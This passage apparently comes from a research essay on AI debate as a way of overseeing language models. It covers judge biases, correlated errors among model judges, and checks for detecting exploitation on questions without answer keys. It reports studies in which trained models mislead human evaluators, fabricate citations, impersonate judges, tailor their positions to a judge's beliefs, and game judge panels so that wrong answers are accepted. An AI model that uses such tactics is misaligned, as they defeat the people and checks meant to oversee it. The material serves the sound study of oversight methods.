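People could read a sample of the debates and check the verdicts, but they might be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that people should rate highly. After this training, human evaluators' false positive rate (how often they accepted wrong answers) rose by 24 percent on QuALITY questions and 18 percent on programming problems. The researchers discovered this by comparing the evaluators' verdicts with the right answers. No opponent argued against the models, and one might have helped the evaluators spot errors.

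People and models can also share a specific bias, such as a preference for longer replies. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares systems that hold spoken conversations, found a length bias of 17.3 percent in model judges and 12.9 percent in human judges. An experimenter who used the human verdicts as the standard would find a gap of only 4.4 percentage points. Some of the preference may be reasonable, because a longer reply can be more helpful, but comparing people with models can't show how much.

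Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. This definition works well for markdown, which most of the model judges favored far more than the two human readers did. But it excludes weaknesses that people and models share. There are probably several. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models.

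Using judges from several companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if their errors were independent.

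Frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence, since the errors of a frontier judge and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. But the majority vote of the three frontier judges was more accurate, at 93.3 percent against 91.5 percent for the mixed group. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, which still requires a small answer key.

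Language models also often make the same mistakes outside judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. The figure doesn't prove that the models share a bias, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but it does show that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

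Kim and colleagues also used each company's best model as a judge that graded other models against its own answers. When its own answer is wrong, such a judge gives credit to models that make the same mistake and marks the right answer wrong. If a debate judge relied on its own answer, a proposer could win by predicting the judge's mistake. The speech might contain no padding or bluster, and a second judge with the same misconception would approve of it.

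On moral questions, the judge and the reviewers may share a prejudice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier. Debates may become fairer if the judge is willing to reconsider a bias once someone points it out, but a judge who enjoys hearing that bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. The paper presents this as an intuition rather than a result. If it is right, reviewers with the same prejudice would think the biased debates were good.

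### Disputes that no fact can settle

A debater can expose an opponent's trick by steering the debate to a final step the judge can check, such as a quotation in a debate about a story or a calculation in a debate about mathematics.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) studied questions where exploitation is harder to notice in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to its true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Most of ethics and the philosophy of mind fits this description. The researchers collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts and rated them by hand.

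One text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9 out of 1 and praised its precision, while three of the researchers gave it 0, 0 and 0.05.

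The critique fails because the first premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they should. A critique making that point scored between 0.95 and 1. An opponent could explain the mistake in two sentences and a careful judge could confirm it, so some claims in a debate can be checked even without an answer key.

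The importance of a point is harder to check than its truth. Another text praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critique replies that someone who likes two candidates almost equally may still do better by voting for only one of them. Four raters found the critique's claims correct or very nearly correct, but gave it overall scores of only 0.27 to 0.35, and none of them considered the issue more than moderately central. A debater could present the same point as fatal to approval voting. The opposing debater could call it minor, but couldn't prove this with a quotation or a calculation.

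The four scores are close, which suggests that careful people can agree about importance. But this is only one example, and the raters belonged to a small group that discussed its larger disagreements.

The objections that are easiest to defend may also be the less important ones. Cooper and colleagues compare two objections to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for welfare. The first, that the theory struggles when the amount of welfare is infinite, is hard to dispute but fairly marginal. The second, that the theory conflicts with strong moral intuitions in particular cases, is more central but will always depend on intuition. A judge that gave weight only to claims it could check would favour the first objection, and a debater could learn to keep the debate on it.

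Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it much harder to separate sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments on subjective questions. Arcadia Alignment worries that on such questions models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. Neither group has trained debaters on them, so both claims are predictions. Cooper and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments are at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere. Partly for this reason, they rate arguments for clarity and give less credit to those whose claims a careful reader can't identify.

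### When length and confidence are good signs

The usual tests for bias assume that length and tone have no bearing on which answer is right. This is clearly true for arithmetic problems. But an ethical argument that deals with six objections may be better than one that deals with two, and it will also be longer.

Among the philosophical critiques, the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, while the model-written ones were disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well on their data just by recognising these differences. If a judge prefers long critiques there, we can't tell from its agreement with the experts whether it is assessing the arguments or just favouring length.

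Calling the preference a bias requires some other standard for what counts as padding. Cooper and colleagues provide one with a rating called "dead weight", the share of a critique that does nothing to criticise the text. A reader can judge this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. But an expert needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short text and critique, and the rating depends on the expert. One researcher supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings.

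Confidence is harder to assess. A debater is overconfident if it says "certainly" about claims that are right only 60 percent of the time, but measuring that percentage requires an answer key. Without one, an experimenter can rewrite a speech in a more tentative tone and see whether the verdict changes. This would show how tone affects the judge, but not whether the debater's confidence was justified.

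Harsh language is also harder to judge without an answer key, because whether it is excessive depends partly on the answer to the question under debate. The Qwen critic's attacks on correct solutions were plainly unwarranted, but strong language may be a fair response to a proposal that would cause great suffering.

### Unknown answers and questions with several

Whether a particular chemical causes cancer may be impossible to establish today, but the question has an answer. Every row of the table above also has a true value, even if nobody knows it, and later experiments might reveal some of these values. Exploitation therefore means the same thing here as in mathematics, but it is harder to measure.

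Other questions may have no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined rating tasks in which more than one rating is reasonable, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic when that depends on cultural context. Researchers often make each rater choose one option, combine the choices into a single label and treat it as the truth. The differences between raters are then a mix of careless mistakes, real differences of interpretation and arbitrary choices between options that a rater finds equally reasonable.

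Scoring judges by their agreement with human labels can make a worse judge look better. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clear and the other 40 could reasonably be labeled either way, and that the human raters label all 40 "toxic". A judge that gets every clear comment right but labels the other 40 "not toxic" agrees with the raters 60 percent of the time. A judge that gets 20 of the clear comments wrong but labels the other 40 "toxic" agrees with them 80 percent of the time.

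Those numbers are invented, but Guerdan and colleagues found a similar problem with five commercial models on real comments. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

The ambiguity also makes the evidence about shared errors harder to interpret. On a set of comparisons about safety, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges agreed with the labels only 71 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The judges may have shared either a bias or a defensible view that was scored as wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels, but its data could not show whether this was due to shared training, or to unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the raters.

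When a question has several reasonable answers, a debater can still win with an unreasonable one, which is an ordinary error. It can also win with a reasonable answer by flattering the judge. The verdict is then acceptable, but it isn't evidence of the answer's merits, and repeated rewards would teach the model to give that answer as if it were the only reasonable one. Under a win-or-lose reward, the model may also gain nothing by saying that both answers are defensible. MCC can't detect any of this because it requires each answer to be either right or wrong.

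### Would the judge disown it on reflection?

Exploitation therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on the right answer. One proposal is that a debater exploits a judge when it wins through an influence that the judge would reject on reflection. For example, if the judge changes its verdict when told that half of a speech repeated a single point, the repetition was exploitation. An argument about animal pain is legitimate if the judge keeps its verdict after being told exactly how the argument persuaded it.

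*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests defining the right answer as the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and help in avoiding their own biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, in which a person is convinced only if the evidence survives their scrutiny.

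The proposal fits many of the clear cases, including fabricated citations and fake endorsements. One problem is that a model may reflect poorly. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to review its verdicts, it often recognised an invented citation and still stood by its choice. A test based on the judge's second look would not have counted those citations as exploitation. The test would have to use the reflection of a better judge, or of the people the judge stands in for.

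Reflection may not lead people to a single answer either. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* questions whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and predicts that disagreements between individuals and cultures would remain even after they reached it. The outcome could also depend on which arguments a person hears first, which a debater can influence.

A debater can also mislead the judge by choosing which honest arguments to present. Suppose it has 20, ten on each side, and training teaches it to mention only the ones that favour its answer. The judge might endorse each of them on reflection and still reach a conclusion that it would have rejected after hearing all 20. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to supply the other ten, which gives debate an advantage over consultancy if the opponent is equally good at finding them.

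Philosophers have had similar trouble defining manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, graphic smoking warnings may count, although many people think they are fair. If it is hidden influence, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target can usually see them. Other accounts say that it makes people respond badly to reasons or adopt faulty beliefs and emotions, but applying these accounts requires already having a view of which reasons are good. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) also finds that bypassing reason is both too broad and too narrow a test, partly because people routinely use mental shortcuts sensibly.

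Some definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to know that its reasons are bad. These definitions fit debate training poorly, because a habit can become more common by earning reward, whether or not the model represents it as a trick. The reflection test is more useful here because it doesn't require this knowledge. It reasonably describes what exploitation would be on a contested question, but applying it still requires judging which influences a thoughtful person would accept.

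### Tricks that anyone can see

An experimenter can notice without an answer key that speeches are getting longer or angrier. Anyone who read a few transcripts would have been suspicious of the Qwen critic's emotional attacks or the DeepMind proposer's impersonations.

Some tricks are detectable without an answer key. A program can check whether a line the debater quotes appears in the solution. An endorsement attributed to a judge who has not yet spoken is fake whatever the right answer is. Fabrications like these are improper even on questions with no agreed answer.

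Spotting a stylistic tactic in a debate doesn't show how it affected the verdict. The weakened DeepMind judge was most reliable in the three-turn debates, despite the bold type, capital letters and accusations. An experimenter who relied on tone might have rejected that format. Only a controlled comparison can show whether a feature changed a verdict, and even that would not show how often the judge was right.

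Answer keys also helped researchers compile the list of suspicious tactics. Kenton and colleagues could connect impersonation and an authoritative tone with exploitation because they saw debaters use these tactics and earn high rewards for wrong answers. On a new kind of question without an answer key, researchers might mistake the winning tactics for good writing.

Penalizing the obvious tricks would help, but it would also change which speeches win. A program can detect padding by counting words and false quotations by searching for the quoted line. But if a debater wins by leaving out the best argument against its answer, the speech contains nothing to flag, and a reviewer will notice the omission only if they think of the argument themselves.

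## Checks and experiments on questions without an answer key

Several teams have run debates on moral and political questions, where even the experimenters have no answer key. They used models that hadn't been trained to win debates, so the results can't show what debaters would learn from being rewarded for winning. But they give some idea of what sways a judge when no fact can settle the question.

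### Choosing a side to please the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models each question several times, in different wordings, and dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently. For the remaining 145, they took each model's usual answer as its prior belief.

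The models then chose a side to defend before a judge, whom the researchers described as someone likely to reject the model's belief. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution was given a vindictive judge. All four models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when the prompt described no judge. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

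These models catered to a judge after being given only a description of the judge, without any reward for doing so. A debater in training usually gets no such description, but on moral questions it could learn the judge's opinions from the verdicts, just as it learns the judge's taste in style.

The vindictive judge was fictional, and the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective. This matters for the rest of the results.

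### Speaking order, persuasion and quality

In the sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying in each round. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, so a second speaker with no advantage should win about 145, give or take 17. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more.

Carro and colleagues attribute this to a judge bias toward the second speaker, but there are other possible explanations. The second speaker had an extra chance to reply, which could help it win by arguing better. The first speaker had also always chosen its side, often to please the fictional judge, and the second speaker got the other side. If the real judge disagreed with the fictional one, the second speaker would tend to have the more popular side.

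The simultaneous debates avoid both problems, because each model argued both sides and the judge read the arguments in both orders. o3 had the highest Elo rating (111) and Gemini the lowest (−88), a gap that predicts o3 would beat Gemini about 76 percent of the time. Every model had a higher rating when it argued for its own belief than when it argued against it.

The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5 percent of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing, and the lowest possible figure is 50 percent. The four models seem to have shared many moral priorities, and the judge may have shared them too. If so, it would favour debaters who argued for those priorities even when both sides argued equally well. Testing debaters on questions where they disagree with the judge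 would distinguish between the two explanations.

GPT-5-chat also compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments *against* the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported, although debaters won less often when arguing against their beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Or an unpopular position may need more explicit support. An answer key could help show whether the debate judge or the quality rater was the better guide, but these questions don't have one.

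Where there is no answer key, a judge can be compared with human raters. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) did this for language-model judges on more than 600 long speeches for or against controversial proposals. The strongest models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave systematically lower scores. Uniformly lower scores don't change the result of a head-to-head debate, where only the difference between the sides matters, but in proposer-critic debate they could make the judge reject more answers. In both formats, agreement with human ratings shows that a judge recognises what people consider a good speech, but not that the judge or the raters are free of bias, or that the speech reaches the right conclusion.

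### Contested claims that do have answers

Some controversial questions do have an answer key. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 68 human judges were split evenly between people with mainstream views of the pandemic and people with sceptical ones. They gave a verdict before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant.

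| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Consultants often talked people out of correct answers. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, and the judge changed their mind in about half of those sessions.

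Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from better and more practised judges. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 people to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants. These judges decided 78.5 percent of debates correctly when the debaters knew the judges' assigned beliefs and 77.3 percent when they didn't. Sharing the beliefs didn't visibly reduce accuracy, perhaps because both debaters had the information, but nobody had trained the debaters to use it.

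A 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used claims about little-known technologies, again with reference answers. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When model judges had no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, but that drop could be chance.

### No one has yet trained debaters on such questions

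As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained debaters by reward on questions without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open issue is whether their results transfer to such questions, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of such transfer. Arcadia Alignment started with checkable tasks because debate would almost certainly fail on fuzzier tasks if it failed on these. That order is sensible, but success on checkable tasks doesn't imply success on fuzzier ones. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of models that learn by playing against themselves, found that most studies in this broader area also use tasks with checkable answers.

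The closest work trains a persuader without an opponent, a setup called consultancy. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model better at shifting another model's opinion on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a trained model with 4 billion parameters won full acceptance from its listener in 52.5 percent of conversations, compared with 25.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model not trained for the task. A small model can therefore learn to persuade another model effectively without a record of right answers. In a debate, an opponent might have made what these persuaders learned less effective.

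*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) trains models on open-ended tasks through an adversarial game in which the players have different information and fixed rules, rather than a judge's opinion, decide the winner. This removes the judge's biases from the reward, but the training then depends on whether winning requires being good at the task.

For debate, Kenton and colleagues propose using a stronger judge that isn't used in training as a stand-in for the truth, and having people audit the results. The stronger judge could share the training judge's weaknesses, so an experimenter would want other checks too.

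### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest check is to run the usual bias tests on finished debates. The experimenter changes a debate and asks the judge to decide it again. The change might be to pad a speech without adding a claim, make a confident speech more tentative, or swap the debaters' order if they wrote simultaneously. The experimenter should make these changes to winning and losing sides alike, and should also have the judge reread some unchanged debates to measure how many verdicts flip by chance.

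This test shows how strongly the judge responds to each feature. If researchers repeat it during training and padding flips more verdicts late than early, the debates must have changed, because the judge's weights stay fixed. The debaters may have moved towards arguments where padding decides the verdict, or the two sides may have become more evenly matched.

The check misses any feature that nobody thinks to change. It is also harder to apply to moral questions, because "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat may be wrong" are different claims, and accepting one while rejecting the other may be justified.

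### Rewriting both sides in one style

An experimenter can test stylistic features together by having another model rewrite both sides in the same plain style, keeping every claim. If a debater has been winning through style, its advantage should shrink. The trained debater should face a version of itself from early in training, because in ordinary self-play both debaters share a style and its effects can cancel out.

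Suppose the two versions debate 200 ethical questions twice each, exchanging sides in between. These results are invented:

| Judge's verdicts on 400 debates | Late version wins | Early version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original speeches | 280 (70%) | 120 (30%) |
| Both sides in plain style | 224 (56%) | 176 (44%) |

Rewriting turned 90 of the late version's wins into losses and 34 of its losses into wins, a net change of 56. If the 124 changed verdicts had been equally likely to go either way, the net change would usually have been below about 22, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The late version's lead over an even split fell from 20 points to 6, so about 70 percent of that lead depended on the wording.

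That 70 percent of the lead may not all be exploitation, because the late version may have explained its points more clearly, or the rewriter may have dropped some of them. To test the second possibility, the experimenter can rewrite both sides in the late version's style instead of a plain one. If the late version still wins about 56 percent of the time, lost content is probably not the explanation. If it wins 68 percent, the plain rewrite probably removed something useful, unless the new rewrite failed to make the two styles match.

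The remaining six points are also ambiguous, since they could reflect better reasons or a false claim that is just as convincing in plain prose. Omissions would also remain after the rewrite, because the rewriter has no reason to restore a missing objection.

### Tracking style against reward

During training, a program can count the words, bold phrases, hedges and citations in every speech and compare the counts with the reward. It is fairest to compare several versions of the same turn, since they share the same question and earlier speeches. The DeepMind training loop already generates such groups. If longer versions consistently earn more reward, the experimenter learns early, and with little extra work, that the judge may be favoring length.

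The warning isn't proof, since a longer version may earn more because it contains an extra argument. The comparison can also fail once a trick has fully taken hold, as impersonation did in the DeepMind runs without a critic. If every version of a turn contains the trick, it can't explain differences in their rewards, so the correlation disappears. The experimenter should therefore also track how common each feature is.

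Tracking suspicious styles does not catch all exploitation. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics, using the model's own judgments as the reward and a format that left little room for reasoning. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and neatly structured, but contained arithmetic errors. Someone checking for padding would have thought the answers were improving.

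### Mixing in questions with known answers

Zhou detected this by checking the judge's verdicts against an answer key that was hidden from the judge and not used in the reward. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent.

An experimenter working on open questions could hide some questions with known answers among them and measure the judge's errors on those. This catches any trick that makes the judge accept wrong answers to the known questions, even one nobody has thought of. It can also put an upper limit on how often the judge accepts wrong answers. When Zhou changed how the judge worked in another experiment, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the true rate was probably below 1 percent.

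Whether the result applies to the open questions depends on how closely they resemble the questions with known answers. Arithmetic would be a poor stand-in for a dispute about animal welfare. Contested factual claims, such as those about COVID-19, are closer, as are forecasts whose outcomes become known later. But a model can learn to argue differently on the two kinds of question even without detecting that some are a test. If the judge can check factual claims but not moral ones, training will reward accuracy on factual questions and may reward flattery on moral ones.

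### Planting flaws

An experimenter can know that an argument contains a mistake without knowing whether its conclusion is true. The experimenter can therefore plant a flaw in a speech, such as a contradiction or a misquotation, and see whether the opponent finds it and whether the judge lowers the speech's score. For comparison, the judge should also read a version with a harmless edit of the same size. To test for bluffing, the experimenter can instead plant a false accusation, such as the claim that a consistent speech contradicts itself, and see whether the judge believes it.

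In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had each model rate its agreement with a political or moral statement from −10 to 10, read a debate between two copies of itself, and rate the statement again. In some debates, they instructed the copy defending the model's original opinion to argue badly, with vague or inconsistent points. The table gives the average change in rating for some of the models, along with the change from rewording the question alone.

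| Model | Reworded question | Both sides argue well | Own side argues badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Llama 70B | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 7B | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Mistral Large moved much further when its own side argued badly, as a judge that attends to the quality of arguments should. Llama 7B moved by almost nine points in both cases, so the debate affected it greatly but the quality of its own side's case made almost no difference. Qwen2 barely moved at all. Rennard and colleagues were studying how firmly models hold their opinions, but the results also suggest that debaters would gain little by arguing better before Llama 7B or Qwen2. The study also included nonsense statements, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles, to test how easily a debate could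 shift a model on a baseless claim.

Real flaws may be subtler than planted ones, because training favours flaws that the judge overlooks, while a contradiction inserted by an experimenter may stand out from the surrounding text. Planting flaws is also a poor test of whether the judge notices omissions or can weigh two sound points against each other, and moral debates often depend on these judgements.

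### Blind review by experts

Experts can assess both of these by reading a random sample of speeches from early and late in training, without knowing which version of the debater wrote each one, who won or what the judge said. They rate whether the claims are correct, how much they matter to the question and how much of the text adds nothing to the argument. They can also list important arguments that neither side made. If speeches from late in training win more often but get no better ratings, the judge is probably rewarding something other than the quality of the argument.

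A distinctive style can reveal which version wrote a speech, so it helps to have the experts read plain rewrites as well as some originals. At Cooper and colleagues' pace of 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and critique, rating 200 such pairs would take one expert between 17 and 50 hours. That is practical a few times during training, but not for every verdict.

Experts may also share the judge's biases or be persuaded by the same misleading argument. If they disagree, the experimenter should keep their ratings separate, because an average would hide a real dispute about values. Choosing experts with different moral views makes a shared bias less likely, but the experimenter can't be sure of including every reasonable view.

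### What passing the checks shows

A judge whose verdict on each question is fixed before the debate would pass every test of style, because padding, tone and speaking order would have no effect on it. Its verdicts could still all be wrong. Qwen2 behaved a little like this, and so did the judge in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, which kept choosing the same side no matter who defended it.

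The style tests can't detect a judge with a moral prejudice, because they change only how an argument is presented and such a judge can be consistent across every version. Planted flaws would expose a judge that ignores the debate, but not one that reads carefully and gives too much weight to one kind of consideration. Questions with known answers show whether the judge is right, but only on those questions. If a judge passes all six checks, an experimenter can reasonably conclude that the tested biases have little effect on it, but would need a separate argument to show that its verdicts on the open questions are right.

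### When a check becomes part of the reward

Debaters rewarded for passing a check would still gain from any bias that the check doesn't cover. For example, if the judge read only plain rewrites of the arguments, training would favour claims that remain persuasive after rewriting, whether or not they are true. It might also favour wording that leads the rewriter to strengthen a weak argument.

Zhou shows how this can happen with a panel of judges. The panel accepted an answer only if models from three families all approved it. When a model was trained with the panel's acceptance as its reward, the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that was not used in the training rose from 56 to 85 percent. The trained model's real accuracy did not change.

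An experimenter should leave some checks out of the reward and also avoid using them to choose between versions of the model. If the experimenter tests 20 versions and picks the one with the best score, that score will partly reflect luck or a weakness in the test. Testing the chosen version again with new questions, planted flaws or reviewers would give a fairer estimate.

Some checks do remain reliable when used as rewards. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accept that answer only if it exactly matched the judge's own. The judge accepted no wrong answers in two rounds of training. Persuasive wording didn't help the model because it couldn't influence the judge's solution. This works when the judge can solve the problem and there is a definite answer to match, as in grade-school mathematics. On questions that the judge can't reliably answer alone,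 the same rule would penalise a debater for correctly changing the judge's mind. For open-ended answers, Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a scoring rubric in advance, but has not tested this.
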